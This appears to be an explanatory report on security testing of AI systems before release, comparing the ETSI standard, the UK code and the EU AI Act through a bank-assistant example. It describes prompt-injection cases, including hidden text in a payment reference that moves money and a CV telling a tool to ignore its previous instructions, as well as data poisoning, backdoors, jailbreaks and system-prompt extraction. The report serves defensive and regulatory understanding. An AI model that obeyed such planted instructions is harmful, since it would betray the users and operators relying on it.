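# Security testing of AI systems before release: what developers must do and what is left to deployers

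## Who tests, what is tested and what a release gate is

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it or measuring what it could do in an attacker's hands. Laws, technical standards and company policies increasingly call for such tests before release, which is when a developer makes a model or system available to others. Some also call for further tests before deployment, which is when an organisation starts using the system for real work. The rules differ on who must test, what the test covers, what result permits release, and what the tester must tell the next party in line.

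In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, one able to perform many different tasks, and sells access to it over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines. A software firm builds a customer-service assistant on that model. The firm writes the assistant's standing instructions, gives it a store of help documents and adds a filter for abusive messages. A bank buys the assistant and connects it to its accounts so that customers can ask about their spending or tell it to make a payment. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

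The firm is a deployer in relation to the laboratory, because it takes a finished model and puts it to use. It is also the developer of the assistant it supplies to the bank, which has to rely on the firm for most of what it can learn about the assistant's defences before switching it on. Such double roles are common, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, expressly allows one organisation to hold several roles at once. The bank would also become a developer if it adapted the assistant by training it further on its own records. Whether a given company must test therefore depends on which hand-over is in question.

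### Models and systems

The laboratory supplies a model, and the bank uses a system built on it. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a model as the trained artefact, a neural network with its architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A system is that model placed in a particular application, with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can underpin many systems, and their risks can differ widely. A recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction, treating models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own.

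In practice, the line between a model and a system is blurry. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature. They found that most official definitions are based on the OECD's, and that the OECD's successive revisions made the boundary less clear. This matters when a court or regulator has to decide who was at fault. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It did not blame the developer of the underlying model, because the parts the app's developers had added led the model to produce the material. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, by contrast, concerned how OpenAI had collected and used personal data for training. OpenAI regained access to the market by adding disclosures to the service, but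 Sun and colleagues point out that the data may by then have been inside the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

### Withstanding attack and helping attackers

People use "security testing" for two different exercises. One checks whether a system withstands attack. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (2023), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described how an assistant much like the bank's could fail. (LLMs are large language models, which produce text.) An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the reference field. Later the customer asks whether they are spending more this month. The assistant reads the transactions, follows the hidden instruction, and sends the customer's money to the attacker. To test resistance to this attack, testers would plant similar instructions in reference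 fields and watch what the assistant does.

The other exercise is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model could help someone do to others. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, had two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both compromised it in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models ran with their cyber safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, disabled. The result therefore shows what the models can do, and AISI cautions that it does not describe their behaviour with safeguards on, as in public use.

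A good result in one exercise is weak evidence of a good result in the other. A model that can break into a hardened network may still follow an instruction placed in a payment reference, and an assistant that leaks account data can be built on a model far too weak to hack anything. Different people are also at risk. A successful attack on the bank's assistant harms the bank and its customers, while the victims of a criminal who uses the laboratory's model to break into a hospital may never have dealt with the laboratory.

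The two exercises do overlap in tests of a model's safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues list "misuse enablement" among attackers' goals, along with disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing information from it. Attackers usually pursue this goal with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers who try to jailbreak a model are attacking it to find out how much of its dangerous capability an outsider could reach.

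### The main attacks, and who can see what they touch

Prompt injection gives an AI system instructions that its operator did not intend. It is direct when the attacker types them in, and indirect when the attacker hides them in material the system will read, such as a web page or the payment reference above. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the tool to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the tool may comply.

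The weakness arises because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and predicts the next fragment. Nothing inside the model marks one part of the text as a command and another as content. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by writing queries in a way that keeps the typed text from ever running. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. Developers can label outside text as data or train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, and both make attacks harder without ruling them out.

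Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. Developers gather much of that data from the open web. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what the pages contain. A relatively small share of poisoned data can be enough. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a phrase that switches the model into behaviour it otherwise never shows, and researchers have found backdoors that survived both further training by a later user and extra safety training. ETSI limits the term "data poisoning" to training data, while CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard, also counts data that a system retrieves while running. A doctored page among the firm's help documents would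 therefore be poisoning only under the draft.

A confidentiality attack extracts information that was meant to stay private, such as training data, the model's parameters or the system prompt (an assistant's standing instructions). Sometimes an attacker can get this information just by asking for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The same techniques work on documents and database rows that an application gives the model to summarise.

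Each attack touches parts that sit with different organisations. In the example, the parties can inspect the following:

| Attack | Laboratory | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | How readily the model obeys hostile users | Its own instructions and filter | Customers' messages and the assistant's powers over accounts |
| Indirect prompt injection | How readily the model obeys planted text | The help documents and the design of the connections | Payment references and the assistant's powers over accounts |
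| Poisoned training data | The training data and the weights | The model's answers, and any training data of its own | The assistant's answers |
| Poisoned retrieved data | Nothing | The help documents | Its own records |
| Confidentiality attack | The training data and the weights | The system prompt | The customer data within the assistant's reach |

No column covers every part.

### Why one party's test cannot stand in for another's

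Suppose the laboratory finds that planted instructions hijack its model once in a thousand attempts. The bank cannot judge from that rate alone whether the assistant is safe to connect, because a hijacked assistant that can only quote help pages gives a wrong answer, while one that can make payments can empty an account. David C puts the possible damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model controls, and the bank chooses those tools. The rate will also be different in the bank's assistant, since the firm's filter may lower it and a long chain of documents and tool calls may raise it.

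Ordinary errors also change with the system in which a model is used. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, contrasts a general-purpose model that makes up a historical fact with a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy. A chatbot with more autonomy may process the wrong refund, or claim to have processed one when it has not. High scores on standard model tests do not rule out these errors.

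Singapore AISI recommends testing under conditions close to real use. Evaluators should access the system as its users will, with the same tools, filters and stored conversation history, but isolated from live services so that a successful attack does no harm. The laboratory cannot do this for the bank, since it has never seen the bank's payment system or the firm's instructions. The firm can get closer by using mock accounts. All the parts are tested together only when the bank connects the assistant to a faithful copy of its own systems. Even that result can become outdated because, as David C warned in 2023, a laboratory can change the model behind its service after the bank has tested it.

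The bank alone has the finished system, but it cannot do all the testing because it sees only what goes into the assistant and what comes out. If poisoned data has left a backdoor triggered by one odd phrase, the bank could ask ten thousand questions and miss it if none contained the phrase. Some laboratories publish their models' weights, but these would be of limited help. Vassilev and colleagues write that conventional scanning of model files is not enough to find such flaws, and that methods for detecting backdoors from a model's inner workings are still only proposals. Even the laboratory may struggle to spot poisoned items in a very large body of training data, but it can keep records. ETSI requires developers to document where their public training data came from, because poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. A laboratory with those records can check a later report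 of a poisoned source against the data it used.

So the bank depends on what the laboratory and the firm pass down, and they cannot judge the final risk without knowing what the bank plans to connect to the model. Even without seeing inside the model, the bank can follow Vassilev and colleagues' suggestion to treat models as untrusted components and build the application so that a hijacked output can do little harm. For instance, the bank's ordinary payment software might refuse any transfer that the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen.

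### The parts of a release gate

A release gate is a decision point at which a model or system may be released only if it meets stated conditions. A rule that requires only testing before release is weaker, because a developer can comply with it and still release a system that failed the test.

A complete gate has five parts. The first is a threat described closely enough to test, such as an outsider hiding an instruction in a payment reference to move a customer's money. The second is a test, in which the bank's testers plant many such references, in varied wordings, in a copy of the live system and ask the assistant the questions customers ask. The third is an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass. The bank has to set it before testing begins, or whoever wants the launch can look at the results and decide that they were good enough. The fourth is a named person with the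 authority to refuse the launch. The fifth is a consequence for failure. The bank might repair the assistant and test it again, launch it without the power to make payments, or drop the project. It must be willing to drop the project because, as David C advises, a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The criterion is the hardest part to write. Singapore AISI acknowledges that no universal threshold exists and suggests two approaches. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and the developer must fix these and retest until they no longer occur. A payment the customer never asked for would be an obvious candidate. Other failures can be judged by comparing the system with an earlier version, similar systems, or people doing the same work. The bank might accept an assistant that gets questions about fees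 wrong no more often than its call-centre staff do.

Passing every test is evidence only about the attacks the testers tried and the number of times they tried them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and that results become outdated as new attacks appear.

### Law, standard and company policy

Gates also differ in their legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope and can be enforced by an authority, while a voluntary standard binds only those who choose to follow it or promise to in a contract. ETSI's text uses "shall" often, but the word marks what an organisation must do to conform and creates no legal duty to conform. NIST's catalogue of attacks includes a notice that it is for voluntary use and has no force of law.

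Voluntary standards can still gain force through purchasing and legislation. ETSI's standard tells developers and deployers who work with an outside provider to look into that provider, and says they should make sure it follows the standard too. If the bank writes this into its contract, the firm has to comply or lose the sale. In legislation, a European standard becomes harmonised when the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC wrote their draft standard on AI cybersecurity to support the AI Act's cybersecurity article. It is still a draft, and its cover warns that it may change without notice.

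A company policy is a developer's own statement of what it will test and what results would make it hold a model back. The policy can be stricter than any law, and the developer can update it for new attacks faster than a standards committee can revise a standard. But the developer also judges whether it has met its own policy, and can rewrite the policy before the next release unless a law or contract prevents this.

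## The ETSI standard and the UK code

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has the most general rule on who must test. Its baseline standard, EN 304 223, covers AI systems in any sector and requires both the developer and the deployer to test them. The standard began as British government guidance, and its testing provisions took shape during a UK consultation in 2024.

### From guidelines to a European standard

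In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with its American counterpart and agencies from other countries. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened in May 2024, contained a draft code of practice based on those guidelines. Officials planned to issue the code as voluntary guidance and then offer it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. They received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question about this plan supported it, according to the government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). But techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its reply saw no need for a new national code.

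The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. In April ETSI (2025) published its own version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items. ETSI put the text through its approval procedure for European standards that autumn and adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, matches the UK code word for word.

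A European standard places duties on national standards bodies but not on companies. ETSI gave those bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition a week later. The Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation, which suggests that EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard.

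The UK government promised to update its code to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026 techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the update as coming soon, but at the end of March the government's website still carried the January 2025 text. In January ETSI was also still working on TS 104 216, which will explain how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. EN 304 223 already refers readers to that document. Without it, a company that claims to conform is relying on its own reading of the provisions.

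### The two duties to test

ETSI's name for a deployer is "system operator". The term covers an organisation that embeds an AI system in its own infrastructure, and also a contractor that does this for somebody else. A provision with "should" in place of "shall" is only a recommendation. These are the provisions of Principle 9, followed by four from other principles that complete the division of work:

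| Provision | Who | What | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Ensure that testing within a security assessment process precedes release | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operator, with developers' support | Test before deployment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent testers with relevant skills | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Share test findings with system operators | Should |
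| 5.2.5-4 | Developer | Check that outputs do not let others reverse engineer the model or its training data | Should |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developer | Check that outputs do not give others unintended influence over the system | Should |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then system operator | Pass on security threats that the developer cannot resolve | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
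| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Should |
| 5.4.1-3 | Developer | Help system operators evaluate changes to a model, for example with preview access | Should |

The developer's duty applies to models, applications and whole systems, so it falls on both the laboratory that trains a model and the firm that builds a product with it. ETSI does not define a security assessment process or list the attacks it must include. Another principle comes closest to such a list. It requires developers and deployers to analyse threats and recommends that they consider data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data. A developer could probably satisfy the wording of 5.2.5-1 with a conventional software test that never sent the model a hostile prompt.

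The operator's duty was added after the draft of May 2024. In that draft, Principle 9 applied mainly to developers, who had to work with operators on testing after deployment. Developers also had to validate that their models "perform as intended", which was the closest the principle ever came to a condition on results. The draft recommended benchmarking and red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, throughout development.

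Some respondents objected that these provisions were too prescriptive. Because of this objection and the lack of an agreed international framework for red teaming, the UK government removed the requirement on intended performance and the mention of red teaming. It also dropped benchmarking, which it considered too high-level. The final code instead gave operators their own duty to test before deployment. The consultation therefore produced the two-stage structure and removed most of the description of what a test should involve.

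The phrase "with support from Developers" is also vague. ETSI does not specify a minimum, so for a developer with thousands of business customers, support might mean an engineer on call or a page of documentation. ETSI does not require outside testers either. A developer's own staff can test the model, and an operator's own staff can test the system.

The two provisions on outputs entered the code because respondents asked for requirements on evaluating outputs. In both, the potential attacker is a system operator or end-user, that is, one of the developer's own customers. The developer may be protecting its trade secrets here as much as anyone else's data.

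### What the developer has to tell the operator

Developers must report the threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include them when they work out how an attacker might reach their own systems. Operators must in turn tell end-users. ETSI recommends that these reports describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it.

A list of unresolved threats is much less informative than a set of test findings. A laboratory that reports one unresolved threat may have tried fifty kinds of attack and fixed everything else, or it may have tried two. The operator can't tell which without seeing what the laboratory tested and how, and sharing that information is recommended (a "should"), not required. Sharing the developer's design documentation is also a recommendation. The UK government chose this because some developers might find it complicated to make the documents available.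 It gave no reason for keeping the draft's recommendation on test findings instead of making it a requirement.

The standard has a similar gap for updates. A major change to a model can invalidate earlier test results, yet ETSI only recommends that the developer test again (5.4.1-2). That recommendation would be unnecessary if every new version counted as a release under 5.2.5-1. Developers must notify operators of security updates but not of other changes to a model, although operators must tell end-users before updating one. ETSI also recommends preview access and versioned interfaces, which let an operator keep using the old model while it tests the new one.

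### What the guides suggest

Many respondents wanted more detail, which the government put in a separate guide to keep the code short. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for each provision in four situations: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud-detection system, a laboratory selling access to a language model, and a small organisation releasing a model openly. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) repeats most of this with little change. Organisations can use other methods and still conform.

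Both guides advise developers to base their tests on the threats they have already identified. The chatbot's developer tests for common weaknesses in language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software-security non-profit, concentrating on instructions hidden in PDF files that users upload. It also tests the ordinary software around the model. The fraud-detection company tries evasion attacks, in which a criminal adjusts a transaction until the model classifies it as legitimate. The laboratory has the longest list of tests, which covers jailbreaks, attempts to extract the model, memorised training data and bias, among other problems.

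In the chatbot example, the operator tests performance under heavy use, accuracy of answers and resistance to common attacks before deployment, and the tests run automatically as the software changes. For independent testing, the guides suggest accredited penetration testers for a chatbot and specialist red teamers for a laboratory's model. A small open-model project can ask volunteers to do it.

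The fraud example shows why an operator would want the developer's findings. The developer discovers that its system stops fewer evasion attacks when a payment goes to a vendor the customer has legitimately used before. An operator who knows this can add a check on payments to familiar vendors. The developer also replaces exact fraud scores with broad risk levels to prevent reverse engineering, because exact scores could reveal which transaction details the model weighs most heavily.

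Elsewhere the guidance softens the duty to re-run evaluations. Sotiropoulos lets the chatbot's developer meet it either by consulting the laboratory's own evaluations or by running tests based on the developer's own uses whenever the model has a major upgrade. Reading the laboratory's results is much less than repeating the tests, and is possible only if the laboratory has shared those results. The guide is stricter than the code on updates. It suggests telling end-users at least a month ahead and giving them at least a month to try the new version.

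Both guides exclude misuse of AI from their scope, though they note that some security measures also reduce it. A laboratory can therefore follow them without measuring whether its model could help someone break into a network. AISI has measured this for OpenAI's models. Neither guide covers how to verify that an organisation has met a provision. Sotiropoulos says standards bodies write a separate specification for that.

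The guides come closer than the standard to setting a condition that a system must meet before release. ETSI suggests building tests into the development process so that teams find and fix problems before release. It also suggests using evaluations and red teaming to help ensure that a language model is of "acceptable quality and security", but leaves each organisation to decide what is acceptable.

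### Open models and organisations with two roles

The division between developer and operator is based on the assumption that the two know each other, but someone who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may not know who is using them. The UK government acknowledges that some of the provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models, and ETSI repeats the point, but neither document exempts open models from testing before release. In the guides, the open-model developer takes the same approach as the commercial laboratory and publishes a summary of its findings alongside the model, with fuller reports for customers who ask. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of each version so that users can check that nobody has altered the download.

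This works reasonably well for sharing information, since a public summary also reaches operators the developer doesn't know. Supporting an operator's own tests is harder. A volunteer project may have nobody to do it, and the open developer in the guides' example earns its income from support agreements, which many downloaders will not buy. The government closed one gap by widening the definition of a developer to include those who adapt a model. A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and supplies the result to others has to ensure that its version goes through a security assessment, whatever the original developer did.

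Under the definitions in the UK code and the ETSI standard, an organisation that builds an AI system and uses it internally is both a developer and a system operator. However, the UK code's table of examples describes such an organisation as likely to be a developer and does not mention the operator's role. A company relying on the table could overlook its duty to test before deployment. ETSI kept the definition but left out the table.

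Even a company that reads the definition correctly may run only one test, because the standard does not prevent a single exercise from fulfilling both duties. In a supply chain, the customer runs the second test and will suffer if the product is weak. An in-house team has no such customer. An independent tester would be the obvious substitute, but ETSI's recommendation on independence is the same for these organisations as for everyone else.

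Resellers are another weak point because the UK code describes businesses that sell models without developing or deploying them as probably outside its scope. If the laboratory sends its findings through a reseller, the code does not require the reseller to forward them.

### The bank's assistant under the standard

In the bank example, the laboratory and the software firm are both developers. The firm is also a system operator if it runs the assistant for the bank under contract. The bank is a system operator, and its customers are end-users. Their tasks divide as follows:

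| Party | Must test | Must pass on or record | ETSI only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The model, before selling access to it | Unresolved threats, to the firm; the origin of public training data, in its own records | Sending the firm its test findings; testing again after a major update |
| Software firm | The laboratory's model again, and the assistant before handing it over | Unresolved threats, to the bank; a record of how it manages its models, data and prompts | Sending the bank its test findings |
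| Bank | The assistant, before customers use it | Unresolved threats and the assistant's limitations, to customers; logs of what users and the system do | Analysing the logs for signs of attack |

One example is the attack in which someone hides an instruction in a payment reference. The laboratory tests its model against planted instructions and finds that some still work. It cannot remove the weakness, so it must tell the firm. The firm adds a filter and tests the assistant with hostile help documents. Some attacks still get through, so the firm must tell the bank. Neither company has to say how many attacks it tried or how often they succeeded.

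The bank then connects the assistant to a copy of its payment system and plants 200 hostile references. Suppose three of them cause the assistant to attempt a payment the customer never requested. ETSI requires the bank to limit the assistant's permissions to those it needs, but an assistant that makes payments needs access to payments. The bank must also apply controls to the risk, and may consider their cost and its own risk tolerance when choosing them. It must warn customers about the threat, though a detailed warning to every customer would also inform attackers.

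After that, the bank can launch. It can conform to the testing provisions whether it adds a confirmation screen and runs the test again or decides that three failures in 200 are tolerable, even if it chose the launch date before anyone saw the results.

### A test without a pass mark

EN 304 223 sets no acceptance criterion, gives nobody the authority to refuse a launch and attaches no consequence to a failed test. One provision does require developers and system operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and an assessor might use it against the bank. But ETSI does not say how to measure whether a system withstands an attack, and it states elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls. The duty to report unresolved threats also makes sense only if developers may release products that have them.

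There are good reasons to leave out a common pass mark. The same provisions apply to a fraud detector, a council's planning chatbot and a laboratory's newest model. A failure rate that is harmless in one could do serious damage in another, so a single threshold would be too lax for some systems or needlessly strict for others. The UK government also wanted a code that small companies could follow, and said repeatedly that it did not want to be prescriptive. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected the requirements to affect them financially or in other ways, though very few supplied figures. Requiring everyone to red team without an agreed method would have added to the expense and produced results that were hard to compare.

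The consultation gives weaker support for leaving out so much detail. When asked whether the draft was detailed enough, 45% of the 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. In its response, the government called the 45% a majority. The most common comment, even among those who said yes, was a request for more detail or guidance. Some respondents also wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory, and fewer suggested a certification scheme. The government decided to build international agreement on a voluntary standard first and to keep talking to the assurance industry.

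That leaves customers to insist on good results, and many of them may not know what to ask for. Before drafting the code, the UK government commissioned a survey of 350 UK businesses that used or were considering AI. Of these, 39% had no specific security requirements or features that they expected AI companies to build in, and another 33% were unsure. The government hoped that companies would compete on security and that a standard would help buyers check what they were getting. But a statement of conformity is of little use to buyers if it can apply both to a product that resisted every attack and to one that failed to resist most of them.

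The argument about prescription is strongest against a single numerical limit for everyone. It is much weaker against a requirement that each organisation choose its own criterion before testing, name the person who decides and record the reasons for any release after a failure. Under that requirement, the shoe shop and the bank could set very different limits. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government bodies, already assigns evidence-based go/no-go decisions to senior responsible owners and governance boards.

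ETSI has announced a further report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. ETSI's list of topics for the report includes deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but not prompt injection, so it may not help the bank decide about its three failures.

A rule like one already in the standard could fill the gap. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must be able to justify the choice in writing, and must assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with end-users. One could read this as covering a component that failed the operator's own test, but ETSI does not say so. The duty to justify falls on system operators, so a developer that releases its own product after a bad result does not have to explain why.

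## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to test AI systems that it classes as high-risk before selling them. The supplier must test the system against thresholds it set beforehand and declare that the system complies with the law. A company that buys the system and uses it unchanged has no general duty to test its security. These rules do not apply yet. The first of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them.

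### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, for which EU safety law requires an outside assessment. Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among these uses. A supplier may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is used in one of these areas, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The supplier must then document that conclusion before release and register the system in an EU database.

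The bank's customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, because making payments and answering questions about spending are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An attacker who hijacks the assistant could still empty an account. Scoring people's creditworthiness is on the list, so a credit-scoring system that the bank buys from a specialist vendor is a better example.

The duty to test falls on the provider. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own loan officers is therefore a provider and must test the system, even if it never sells it.

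### Testing against thresholds

Article 9, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, and adopts measures against them. The provider must test the system to help choose those measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other technical requirements. These include cybersecurity, so the duty covers security tests even though Article 9 does not mention attacks.

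Providers can test at any stage of development, but they must test before marketing the system or putting it into service. They have to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Suppose the vendor of a credit-scoring system worries that applicants will learn which answers raise their scores. It sets a limit of ten approvals for a test on 1,000 applications that the system rightly refused. It then changes one answer in each that a lender could not easily check, and 25 are approved. The vendor cannot now raise the limit to 25, because the threshold had to be defined before the test.

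The vendor could set a new limit of 30 and run the test again. Article 9 does not expressly forbid this, but the vendor would have to defend the looser limit as appropriate for a system that helps decide who gets a loan. The Act sets no numerical limits for such tests. It requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgment.

The ETSI standard has no such rule, but Article 9 covers a narrower range of harms. A fraudster who manipulates a score to get a loan mainly costs the bank money, which is not a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's separate article on security still requires the vendor to deal with that attack.

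The Act also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, alone or with prospective deployers. A bank could use this to try the scoring system on its own applications before buying it, but it is not obliged to take part.

### Resistance to attack

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

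- data poisoning, such as slipping invented repayment histories into the training data;
- model poisoning, which is tampering with a ready-made component used in training;
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err, like the altered applications above;
- confidentiality attacks, which might recover past borrowers' details from the model.

The article also mentions "model flaws" without explaining them, and it does not name prompt injection. If the scoring system used a language model to read applicants' letters, an applicant could hide an instruction to award a high score. The general rule appears to cover this, since it would be an attempt by an outsider to alter the system's output, so a vendor that did not test for it would be taking a legal risk.

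The Act is less clear about how much resistance is enough. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but simply "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, the second requirement is one that no language model meets, but the next sentence of the article softens it by requiring security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics, without explicitly mentioning cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both the robustness and the cybersecurity provisions. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC is supposed to supply some of the missing detail.

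Article 15 covers only whether a system withstands attack. The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover what a model could help an attacker do.

### The records and the sign-off

Before release, the provider has to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The vendor that failed its first test therefore has to include the report showing 25 approvals along with the report of the later pass, and an authority that reads both will see that the limit changed. Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, can present the required information on a simplified form.

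This file is for authorities and outside assessors, while the bank gets the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them. Article 15 also requires the instructions to include accuracy metrics, but it doesn't require security metrics. A vendor might report that 1% of manipulated applications changed the outcome, or it might only describe the system's protection as high, which would be much less useful to the bank. Even so, a binding duty to report tested levels gives buyers more than ETSI's recommendation to share findings.

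The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For stand-alone systems outside biometrics, Article 43 prescribes a self-assessment, so nobody outside the company has to repeat a test or read a report. Under the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and verifies that it designed and developed the system as documented.

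The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out such assessments. For AI in a regulated product, the assessment follows the law for that product, with the AI requirements added. Regulation 2026/1744 clarified that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If product law lets manufacturers avoid one by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

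Together, these provisions form a release gate:

| Part of the gate | What the Act requires | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the attacks in Article 15 | Which attacks are relevant |
| Test | Testing before marketing or first use | The method and the number of attempts |
| Acceptance criterion | Thresholds defined before the test | The figures |
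| Decision | Signed test reports and a declaration of conformity | Who in the company can refuse release |
| Consequence of failure | No lawful release until the system complies | Whether to repair the system or abandon it |

Authorities can enforce this pre-release requirement by demanding the technical documentation, ordering a non-compliant system off the market and imposing fines. But they will check most stand-alone systems only after release, if at all. Until then, the company that wants to sell the system decides what counts as passing and judges the results. The Act allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for these systems too, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

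### What deployers have to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties in twelve paragraphs, none of which requires a security test before use. A bank that uses a scoring system, for example, must follow the system's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. If the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them. Employers must inform staff before using a high-risk system at work, and public authorities must check that the system is in the EU database.

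The bank's closest duty to testing is monitoring the system once it is in use. If the bank has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the vendor and the authorities. This gives the bank an incentive not to run its own attacks, because they may reveal a reason to suspend a system it has just paid for. Financial institutions fulfil the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial law.

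Before first using a credit-scoring system, deployers must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an edition of the Act with an introductory note. This means working out who could be harmed and how, which a bank can do without attacking the system.

ETSI's voluntary standard includes a duty to test before deployment, so on this point it requires more of the bank than the AI Act does. Other laws may close part of the gap. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to test their computer systems regularly. The AI Act leaves such duties in place, but a hospital or an employer may have no equivalent duty.

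One argument for placing the main duty on the provider is that it has the training data and the model, and one thorough test can serve hundreds of customers. But if a bank feeds a credit-scoring system from a database that call-centre staff can edit, the provider's tests may provide little evidence of what a dishonest employee could do. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to find out before the first loan decision.

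### When a deployer becomes a provider

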